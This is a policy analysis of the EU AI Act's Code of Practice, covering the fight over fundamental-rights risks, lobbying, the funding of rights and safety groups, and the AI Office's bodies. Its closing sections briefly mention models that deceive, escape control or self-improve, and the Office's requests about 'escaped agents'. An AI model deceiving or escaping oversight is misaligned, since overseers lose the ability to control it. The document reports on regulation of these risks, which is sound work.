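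Critics also cited Article 51, which lets the Commission place a model in the stricter class if its impact equals that of a model with high-impact capabilities. But Article 51 is about classifying models, and the dispute was about which risks their makers must assess. Still, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave critics a good example of how awkward the chairs' reading could be. By its maker's account, R1 took too little computing power to train to enter the stricter class automatically, but the Commission could still put it there because of its number of users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code and ignored the bias and disinformation those users would encounter.

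In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) argued that a model that has crossed the threshold for systemic risk should not have to meet a capability test again for each separate danger. But that reading would leave the phrase about capabilities in Article 3(65) with no effect, and courts are reluctant to read a law that way.

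The chairs were right about the test, but I don't think it supports their conclusion. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which doesn't require a harm to be new. Companies use a model to sort job applications because it understands text well, and its bias can spread through thousands of firms for the same reason. CDT Europe also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This evidence covers only one dialect, but it shows that discrimination can grow with capability.

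Recital 110 supports the same conclusion. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but cannot use them to override the articles. Recital 110 lists the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among its examples of systemic risk. It also says that international approaches have identified harmful bias and discrimination as needing attention, in the same passage as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, lawmakers took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international text on advanced AI. Caroli would have known how the Act was drafted because she helped write it as a parliamentary adviser.

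The chairs' own second draft also counts against them, because it included discrimination on its main list even though "specific to high-impact capabilities" was already the first consideration behind that list. Less than three months later, the chairs reached the opposite conclusion from the same consideration, and they never explained what was wrong with the earlier one.

On balance, the text does not require every company to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. But every developer must find out whether its model could discriminate at scale, and whether that risk comes from the model's capabilities.

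### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT Europe went through the laws that the chairs had named and found gaps in each.

- **The AI Act's rules on systems.** A product built on a powerful model may not be high-risk, in which case those rules add little or nothing. If it is high-risk, its maker only has to reduce risks that it can reasonably deal with through the product's own design or by giving technical information. It usually can't rebuild the model underneath.
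- **Data-protection law.** Regulators were still deciding, case by case, when the law covers a model at all.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to rights falls only on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to designated companies and requires no assessment of rights.

The smaller firms would also have lacked information. The third draft asked developers to record how they checked their training data for bias, but did not require them to share this with the firms that build on the model. This was the weakest part of the chairs' case, because it left companies to deal with bias when they might lack both the documents to detect it and the means to fix it.

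Some problems, such as sexual images of children in training data, are the developer's responsibility. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point to LAION-5B, a public training dataset in which outside researchers found such material. The researchers could check only because the data were open. Most developers keep their training data closed, so only they can clean it before training.

The Digital Omnibus on AI has since weakened the chairs' argument further by delaying the high-risk rules that were supposed to deal with discrimination.

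### The lawmakers' letter

On 25 March 2025 a group of current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Fortune published the full letter, whose first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. The lawmakers insisted that threats to democracy and fundamental rights are systemic risks, which the developers with the greatest impact must assess. They called it dangerous and undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. They also warned that developers with more extreme political positions could use untested models to distort European elections.

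Benifei told Fortune that he suspected American pressure, and said it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. He had met the AI Office's experts the same day and left thinking the changes could still be reversed. Schaake, replying for the drafters, said they looked forward to further discussion. The Commission withheld its position until the final draft.

Negotiators' statements about what a law means, made a year after they agreed it, are weak legal evidence, because they have an interest in the answer and a court would look at the text first. The letter mattered more politically, because the Commission was about to judge whether the Code was adequate and the negotiators were the people most likely to object in public. Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years, so her article and his letter are not independent accounts of what Parliament intended.

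### The civil-society letter

*Civil society's urgent warning* followed within three days. It also went to Virkkunen, and it cites the lawmakers' letter. Its signatories were worried about discrimination and other rights risks, and about sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. They listed six consequences of the third draft:

- Companies would pick which of these risks to examine, instead of investigating them according to principles in the Code.
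- The job of assessing them would move to the firms that build products on the models.
- Independent assessors would check only the risks that the developer had identified.
- Developers could refuse to tell European firms about risks they had not selected.
- The Code would be a poor basis for later technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.
- Europe would depart from an international consensus. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, counts bias, privacy violations and both kinds of abusive image among the established harms of general-purpose AI.

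Most of these objections are versions of one accurate complaint, that nearly every duty in the draft applied only to risks on the company's own list. The appeal to the International AI Safety Report is weaker than it looks, since a report can call a harm well established without saying that it meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The appeal was still awkward for Bengio, who was one of the Code's chairs.

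The signatories then answered three arguments for the draft. On existing company frameworks, they said these were inadequate. The chairs' explainer cited nine, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, and the signatories said only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

They replied to the chairs' argument that rights risks arise in finished products by saying that such risks also come from how developers train and adjust a model, and that the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks whatever duties others have. This is their best answer, because they accept that the chairs were partly right about where harm happens but show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

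They replied to the argument from Article 3(65) by saying that the definition expressly includes fundamental rights. They quoted the lawmakers' description of systemic risks as "significant due to their reach" or their effects, and said that these risks need no further narrowing. The quotation leaves out the words about high-impact capabilities, which the chairs relied on.

Sixteen names appear under the letter, eleven organisations and five individuals. The organisations are:

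- 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online
- Ada Lovelace Institute
- ARTICLE 19
- Avaaz
- CDT Europe
- Digihumanism
- ECNL
- European Writers' Council
- Pour Demain
- SAIL, a Polish-run AI stewardship lab
- The Future Society

The individuals are Chiara Gallese, Karine Caunes, Marta Bieńkiewicz, David Evan Harris and Piotr Brzyski. Harris also co-wrote the article with Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, so some of the spring's protests came from the same few people.

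Pour Demain and The Future Society, which both specialise in the most advanced models, joined ECNL, CDT Europe and ARTICLE 19 in asking for discrimination and privacy to be made compulsory risks again. The dispute therefore did not divide neatly between rights groups and people who worry about powerful AI. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC and the Future of Life Institute did not join the request. BEUC's absence can't have been due to indifference, because it sent the chairs its own comments the following week.

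### What each side told the chairs

The rights groups that published comments on the third draft all objected to how it treated rights, but their tones differed widely. CDT Europe wrote a seven-page legal argument that praised parts of the draft, including the duties to get an outside assessment before releasing a model and to define an unacceptable level of risk, but objected that the risk tiers would not cover rights. One criticism, that the chairs had left out environmental risk altogether, was wrong, because the appendix lists it.

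The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) belonged to three of the four working groups. It called optional assessment of rights "UNACCEPTABLE" and contrary to Article 56(4) of the Act. That article is a poor basis for the objection, because it directs the AI Office to see that codes have clear objectives and take account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people, but does not specify which risks a code must contain. CAIDP's advice that the chairs replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" was more useful.

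BEUC was the politest. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), it thanked the chairs for their openness and for the workshop of 24 March. It accepted that the Act limited what a code could do and that the final version was unlikely to change much, so it commented only on transparency and the list of systemic risks. It still thought the Act left "ample margin" for better consumer protection.

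Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, said in its *EU AI Act* that it had also objected to the main list of risks since the first draft. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of guessing what the technology would look like years ahead. Rights groups say much the same, though Hugging Face was also concerned about small developers' costs.

Safety groups mostly ignored the split in public, and none seems to have published a defence of it. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, released a sample safety framework built around the third draft's four risks, but said that it did not represent METR's view of an ideal framework. The Future of Life Institute seems to have taken no public position. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the final Code without arguing over what the Code should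 have contained.

The safety groups could easily stay silent because they had nothing to win back, as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control were on the main list in every version. They may also have feared that a fight over the list would sink a Code that the companies were already threatening not to sign. Or they may have taken a side in their written comments, which participants submitted through a survey and which could differ considerably from what they published. The public record shows only that the split favoured the safety groups' subjects, the chairs defended it, and the two organisations close to the safety side that spoke up both opposed it.

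### What the final Code kept

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has no optional list of risks. It requires a company to always treat cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks, and to search for others. The search starts from the types of risk in the Act's definition, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that these include risks to fundamental rights.

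A company assesses the risk of discrimination roughly as follows. Before releasing a model, it lists the risks the model might pose to fundamental rights, drawing on research, past incidents, similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office has sent it or published. It considers what kind of risk discrimination would be and what might cause it, then decides whether the risk is systemic. If it is, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk, and reduce it if it is unacceptable. If the risk is not systemic, the analysis ends.

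This is much better for the rights groups than the third draft, because a company now has to ask the question. The duty to consider information from the AI Office could also help them. If they persuade the office to publish evidence of discrimination by a type of model, signatories must consider it.

The company still makes the final decision. When in doubt, signatories must interpret the list in light of Article 3(65), which brings back the argument over capabilities. The Code also refers to "each systemic risk that Signatories defined systemic risk tiers for", which implies that some identified risks need no tiers. In *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the GPAI Code of Practice*, Karathanasis (2025) asked whether developers would exploit the ambiguity of "systemic risk", and the final Code leaves them room to do so.

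Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the result and wrote that the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. That is an overstatement, since four of them are compulsory and the rest depend on the company's judgement. They seem to have known this, because they recommend adding discrimination to the appendix in the next revision, due by 2027. They thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to the brief. This does not mean that the experts endorsed it, but it is the nearest thing to a sign that people at the institute were comfortable with restoring rights to the Code.

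### Reactions to the final Code

Benifei said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But he, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They asked why Parliament had not seen these changes when most providers had reportedly received the full text.

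WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that had criticised the third draft, called the final version more balanced in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It welcomed the broader approach to systemic risk but thought the Commission had put private companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), welcomed the safety chapter as likely to push leading developers towards safer practices. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, still found the Code too prescriptive, though it accepted that the chairs had streamlined the safety measures.

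The chairs had put fundamental rights back into the compulsory search, yet nearly all the big developers signed the Code. According to Torchio and Goodgeri, only one of the largest companies had refused by September 2025. This is some evidence against the case for the third draft. The developers may have signed because the search is a small burden when they also judge its result.

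## Funding and the claim to speak for civil society

Many rights groups depend on foundation grants. One of their funders, the European AI & Society Fund, collects money from foundations and passes it on to organisations that work on AI across Europe. Its *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (June 2023) looks mainly at how to attract more donors. Near the end, the fund complains that the much richer Future of Life Institute, which had published its pause letter three months earlier, was passing for the voice of rights groups.

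### Small budgets on the rights side

The Fund surveyed only its own grantees, in February 2023. It also looked up funders in public sources and drew on interviews with 11 European foundations. The survey was voluntary and confidential, and grantees could report their figures in any format, so the Fund warned that the data were hard to compare. Grantees were nervous about discussing money because they feared they might lose grants.

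The Fund concluded that the field was "small and financially precarious". Even EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, which it called anchor organisations, had fairly small budgets. Grantees named 41 foundations that funded them, but they relied heavily on three for core costs: Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Some of these big funders were rethinking their strategies, which worried several grantees. Many said that without a further grant they would have to cut back their AI work sharply or stop it.

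Few foundations had a programme for AI, and some foundation staff thought the subject too complicated. EU money was also hard to get. One EU programme offered €16 million across five priorities, with a minimum grant of €75,000, and some grantees did not apply because of the paperwork.

The European AI & Society Fund raises money for these groups, so it had a reason to stress how poor they were. Its later grants suggest it wasn't exaggerating much. In *Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge*, the Fund promised €1.89 million to 18 grantees for the 18 months to December 2025, an average of €70,000 a year each, or roughly the cost of one employee.

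### The "civil society view"

The Fund wrote that the institute "presents itself as a civil society organisation" and attends many of the same policy forums as the Fund's grantees. It added that Elon Musk's foundation largely funded the institute, and that most signatories of the pause letter already had a voice in policy through industry or academia. It predicted that many policymakers would take the institute's position as the "civil society view" and overlook the groups working on fundamental rights, social justice and affected communities.

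The Fund named no policymaker who had made this mistake. That September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement, but its signatories included the heads of AI companies, so she is very unlikely to have taken it for one made on behalf of civil society.

The institute is a non-profit that refuses money from AI companies and governments, so it counts as civil society on any ordinary definition. The better objection to its speaking for civil society is that it represents nobody in particular. Its staff develop its positions, and a board of five checks that they fit its mission. BEUC has a much stronger claim to represent people, because national consumer organisations belong to it and help fund it. According to BEUC's *Financial Information*, full members contribute 0.45% of their income, and BEUC accepts no corporate funding. EDRi also has members, but it allows corporate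 donations of up to 30% of its yearly budget.

A foundation grant doesn't give an organisation a public mandate either. The Fund wrote only that its grantees "address" affected communities, which is a more modest claim than saying they speak for them.

### Musk's share of the institute's money

The Fund gave no source for its claim about Musk, but news outlets had reported it that spring. DW, citing the Transparency Register, the EU's official list of lobbyists, reported that Musk was the institute's primary funder. Reuters corrected its article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* to state that the Musk Foundation is a major donor, not the primary one.

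The Future of Life Institute's accounts show that the Fund was wrong. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* reproduces figures from the institute's US tax filings up to 2024, and the institute's own *Financial Statements* cover 2025.

| Year | Contributions received |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020, all seven years | $13.5 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million |
| 2022 | $21,898 |
| 2023 | $4.9 million |
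| 2024 | $21.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million |

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Everyone else, including Musk, gave about $19 million between the institute's founding and the end of 2022, less than 3% of the total. Musk paid for the institute's first grant programme, so the claim may have been true of its early years. An entry in the EU register covers a single financial year, so his foundation could also have been the largest donor in one particular year. But in 2022, the last full year before the Fund's review, all donors together gave less than $22,000.

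Much of the Fund's complaint still holds after the correction. The Fund worried more broadly that technology fortunes were flowing into new philanthropies where founders have more say and there are fewer checks. Buterin's fortune also comes from technology, and his gift was far larger than anything Musk could have given.

The Future of Life Institute lost about $214 million on asset sales in 2021 and 2022 and, according to its published accounts, granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations in 2022. It ended that year with net assets of $11.6 million.

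### The institute's account of its independence

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that Buterin's gift came without conditions and that he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". The institute refuses donations from Big Tech and from any company trying to build AGI, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has sat on the board since the beginning, has donated in the past. It adds that he is only one of five board members and that its conflict-of-interest rules apply equally to all of them.

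An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page said more bluntly that donors do not influence the institute's positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The newer wording describes the same board seat, so the change may be only in presentation.

The institute also says that it has received more than 1,800 donations and tries to diversify its funding. Those donations pay for very little of its work. In 2024 individual and new donors gave $85,000, while the institute spent $17 million. In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation supplied 99% of the institute's revenue, according to the audited accounts. The institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board.

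The institute's entry in Germany's federal lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) describes the Lightcone money as an unrestricted donation. The institute says it covered most of its 2025 spending from "our funds functioning as an endowment". The Lightcone Foundation therefore probably holds part of what Buterin gave.

The institute's funding arrangement supports its claim that no outside donor controls it. A rights group can lose its core funding when a foundation changes strategy, but the institute can't. But the arrangement also means that no outside funder can withhold money if the institute neglects the people it says it wants to protect.

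### Comparing budgets

The European AI & Society Fund has grown since 2023. The Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it raised €10 million in 18 months and has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organisations in 27 countries. EDRi has also begun giving money to its own members, 16 of which received small grants in 2025 (EDRi, 2026). The Future of Life Institute gave away $26.7 million in 2025, more than the Fund has awarded in total, and also spent $5.8 million on media and outreach. But the institute works worldwide, and its accounts do not show how much it spent on Brussels.

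Since 20 September 2021, non-commercial organisations in the EU's Transparency Register have had to declare their whole budget instead of their lobbying budget, according to *The Future Society* on LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database run by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, says that only a small part of such a budget goes on EU lobbying and calls comparisons between categories "factually misleading".

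LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* gives a lobbying budget for 2020, and its *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)* gives one for 2019. LobbyFacts flags both budgets as so high that the organisations may have over-declared. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high* gives the digital industry's lobbying total, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the register.

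| Who | Amount | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi | €300,000 to €399,999 | 2020 | EU lobbying, 5.5 full-time posts |
| BEUC | €2.5 to €2.75 million | 2019 | EU lobbying on all subjects, from food to finance; 24.75 posts |
| The Future Society | €1.99 million | 2023 | Whole budget |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million | 2025 | All spending worldwide |
| Digital industry | €151 million | 2025 | EU lobbying |

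These figures cannot be used to rank the institute, EDRi, Access Now and BEUC by current spending on lobbying in Brussels. BEUC's figure is about seven times EDRi's, but BEUC also lobbies on medicines, energy, banking and air travel.

Entries in the German register still include lobbying costs, but the institute's entry shows how uninformative these figures can be. For 2025 the institute declared spending of €0 and no staff time, yet the same entry lists three people who lobby for it directly and describes meetings with members of the Bundestag. Those meetings must have taken at least a few hours and some money for travel.

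### AlgorithmWatch's $336 million

In their case against longtermism, Loi and colleagues say the movement receives "outsized resources". They write that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed $336 million to AI safety research "focused on alignment". The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Their footnote leads to a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The post's figure covers all of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety worldwide since 2017, without separating out alignment. That spending was about 12% of the $2.8 billion the foundation had given to all causes. The average grant was $1.67 million and the median was $257,000, so a few very large grants must have made up much of the total.

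The figure AlgorithmWatch used is decent evidence that one foundation takes AI safety very seriously, but it was already two years old at the time and doesn't show how much money reached Brussels. Open Philanthropy lists four general grants to the Future of Life Institute for 2017 to 2020, totalling $626,000, all from before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### Separate donors

EDRi thanks 14 foundations and funds for their support in 2025, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Open Society Foundations, Luminate, Stiftung Mercator and the European AI & Society Fund. The Future of Life Institute does not list any of them as a donor.

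The two sets of donors describe their purposes differently, which helps keep the groups apart. The Fund found that foundations in its field mostly come to AI through democracy, human rights and social justice. Open Philanthropy files its grants to the institute under "Global Catastrophic Risks". An organisation that wanted to study both discriminatory welfare software and dangerous model capabilities would have to present half its work to each funder as a side interest. Some foundations fund by invitation only, so a group needs an introduction from someone the foundation already knows. The Fund makes such introductions for its grantees and brings them together at meetings, where they can plan joint campaigns.

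Donors may also be following an existing division, since people give to causes they believe in. EDRi, Access Now and ECNL signed the institute's letter on general-purpose AI in October 2022 despite their separate funding.

Both sides receive money made in the technology industry. Luminate belongs to the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, as does AI Collaborative, which supports the Fund. The Hewlett Foundation, set up by a founder of Hewlett-Packard, also supports the Fund.

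No donor in these records funds both a rights group and a safety group. The nearest case is The Future Society, which belongs fully to neither side. Its largest listed donors in 2023 were DALHAP Investments, which gave €750,000, and the Future of Life Institute, which gave €365,000, or 18% of its budget. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave €155,000. The Fund looked into McGovern's giving for its 2023 review, which does not say that McGovern funded any rights group.

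### What money can show

Funding most clearly affects whether an organisation can take part at all. The European Disability Forum used to rely on digital-rights groups for guidance on AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *About Us* quotes the Forum's director as saying that the Fund's support gave the Forum a full-time AI policy officer, and that it now contributes to the debate itself.

Funding is a poor guide to who wins. The institute published its first position paper on the AI Act in August 2021, a year in which it paid only about $191,000 in salaries, though it may also have used contractors. Its best claim to influence dates from early 2022. By the 2023 trilogue it had a much larger staff, but lawmakers still turned down most of what it asked for. The rights groups won the fundamental rights impact assessment with far less money.

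Industry lobbying has also had mixed results. Spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. In 2026 the companies got a delay to the high-risk rules, but the duties for general-purpose models, which some of the largest companies had opposed, stayed on schedule.

A grant does not show that the donor controls the recipient. The Future Society signed the institute's letter in 2022 and received a grant from it in 2023, but in 2025 it signed the protest against the third draft of the Code of Practice and the letter against delaying the Act, neither of which the institute signed.

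Funders think that money works slowly, by paying people to stay on a subject. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog writes as an Open Philanthropy grantmaker that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years", and gives the draft Code of Practice as one example. A grantmaker has an interest in believing this. Transparency International EU (2025) warns that even access to officials "does not equal legislative impact", and funding is a step further from that impact because it only pays for the people who ask for the meetings.

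## Access to officials and influence inside the AI Office

Companies met EU officials far more often than rights groups or safety groups did during negotiations on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found that in 2023, the year of the trilogue, businesses and their lobby groups accounted for 66% of the meetings on the Act held by members of the European Parliament and 86% of those held by high-level Commission officials.

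Companies held 86 of every 100 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials, about six times as many as everyone else combined. The other 14 were shared among digital-rights organisations, catastrophic-risk groups, trade unions, universities and others, so moving meetings between EDRi and the Future of Life Institute would not have changed the companies' lead. Parliament was more open, with roughly two business meetings for every meeting with anyone else.

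Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it released the figures to influence the last weeks of the negotiation. In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, it attributed the Article 6 filter on high-risk systems to that lobbying. Its count can't prove this, because meeting records don't show whether anyone was persuaded. The Commission figure also leaves out meetings with the junior officials who draft texts. Nobody seems to have published separate counts for rights groups and safety groups, so it is unknown which got more meetings.

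### The workshops on the Code of Practice

Companies also had better access to the people drafting the Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the process using interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. They published *Coded for Privileged Access* in April 2025, while the chairs were finishing the text.

The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. It invited just over 30 of them, the companies that build the models, to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of these were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The AI Office had committed to sharing the minutes with the other participants, but insiders said it never did.

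The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during meetings, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Without a full list, outsiders can't count how many rights groups and safety groups were in each working group.

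Civil society got one workshop of its own, in March 2025, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said the organisers told participants to expect only minor changes from then on. The final Code changed more than that, again requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights. Lawmakers had protested in the meantime, so the workshop may not have caused the change.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but they did not have far more time with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the Code would become weaker without them.

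The lobbying papers help explain the dispute over the Code's list of compulsory risks. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft did roughly that. The chairs had a legal argument for the change and may have reached it on their own. No comparable document shows a safety group asking for it, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was among the critics whom the investigators quoted. He said that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

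### The consultants' ties to the companies

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. All three had commercial links to companies that the Code would cover:

- Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024.
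- Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of the think tank, which charges €15,000 to €30,000 a year for membership.

According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The summaries matter because hundreds of comments arrive within weeks and the chairs may never read the originals. Under EU financial rules, the Commission must reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect its ability to do the work impartially. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied these rules for Parliament, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but thought they might still be a political problem.

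The investigation does not show that any consultant left out or softened a comment. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the Commission had not replied by publication, so outsiders could not check whether the consultants had declared their ties.

### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act gives civil society a formal role in only one body, the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board. In July 2025, rights groups complained that the forum did not exist yet. The call for applicants closed that September, and seven months later the Commission had not announced any members.

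ECNL then organised a letter to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* lists 30 organisations and five individuals as signatories, including all five main rights groups. No safety group signed. The signatories argued that without the Forum, influencing how the Act is applied required established contacts and an office near the Brussels institutions. That shuts out groups working with the people AI systems harm most. The large rights groups already have such contacts, so they were partly speaking for smaller organisations.

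The Commission appointed the Forum on 1 June 2026, choosing 174 members from more than 700 applicants. It first met on 19 June, three days after Parliament approved the amendment delaying the high-risk rules. ECNL regretted in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the Forum had missed that debate, as well as the work on guidelines for the bans and for high-risk systems.

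ECNL counted 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members and concluded that only a fifth of the seats went to groups that promote rights and the public interest. This is a rough measure, since a trade association can be a non-profit and an academic can care about rights. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and academics count as non-commercial. ECNL's figure therefore shows that campaigners are a small minority, but not that the Commission broke the rule.

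Rights groups are still fairly well represented on the Forum. Karolina Iwańska of ECNL, Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Catelijne Muller of ALLAI have seats, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is one of five permanent members. On 16 November the members elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, who had led the legal criticism of the Code's third draft, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones.

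The co-chairs have limited power. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them. The Commission must also consult it when preparing requests for technical standards, an area where rights groups have complained about industry's dominance since 2021. At the November meeting, the AI Office asked members to discuss either AI companions, a natural subject for consumer groups, or AI agents, a natural subject for safety groups. Neither topic covers policing, migration or welfare.

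Companies that signed the Code have a separate channel, the Signatory Taskforce, which has met at least four times. The Forum has met twice.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed a scientific panel on the same day as the Forum. Its 60 experts advise the AI Office on general-purpose AI models, and one of their main jobs is to alert it to systemic risks. They serve in a personal capacity, and the law requires them to be independent of any AI provider and to publish declarations of interest. Most work in universities, and ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

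People from the safety side are prominent on the panel. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and earlier ran the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. Other members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired two of the Code's working groups, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The panel also includes the legal scholars Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard and the philosopher Judith Simon.

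This balance exists because the Commission wanted expertise in testing models, cyberattacks, misuse and measuring computing power, which safety organisations have worked on for years. Campaigners with expertise in other subjects, such as welfare offices' use of software, would have had little reason to apply.

The panel has been closer to enforcement than the Forum. On 9 October the Commission convened it for a special meeting with Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The agenda covered models escaping control, whether people can still monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, before the Forum had elected its co-chairs.

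### Effective altruism in the safety unit

Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. The article, a comment piece published by the regulatory news service MLex on 25 March 2026, said that the movement's focus on catastrophe holds "increasing sway" in the unit and could affect how the office regulates companies. Bertuzzi wrote that this agenda competes with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights.

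The article raises three possibilities that each need their own evidence: that the links exist, that they change the office's priorities, and that those priorities come at the expense of people's rights.

Catastrophic-risk groups probably have links to the AI Office. Luca Bertuzzi, who covers the office closely, broke the news in December 2025 that Matthieu Delescluse would head its safety unit. Effective altruists have encouraged people to work on AI policy in Brussels, and the office had trouble finding staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent every member state. Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in a well-staffed office, but the complaint is common. People already worried about advanced AI were probably more willing than others to accept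 these conditions.

It is much less clear how many officials have such links and how strong the links are. "Many" could mean eight people or thirty. A link could be a past job at an organisation that the movement's donors fund, or a weekend at a conference ten years ago. No other outlet seems to have independently confirmed the claim, and neither the Commission nor any effective altruist organisation seems to have responded publicly.

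Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked Virkkunen about the office's technical capacity. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes her reply that the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. She said most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This doesn't contradict Bertuzzi, because a cybersecurity engineer can also be an effective altruist. Delescluse, the person in charge, has two decades of experience in digital policy, a fairly conventional background for a Commission official.

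### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office's decisions since 2 August 2026 are better evidence of its priorities than its staff's connections. On that date it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Closer to the concerns of |
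|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models | Both |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control | Safety groups |
| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents | Safety groups |
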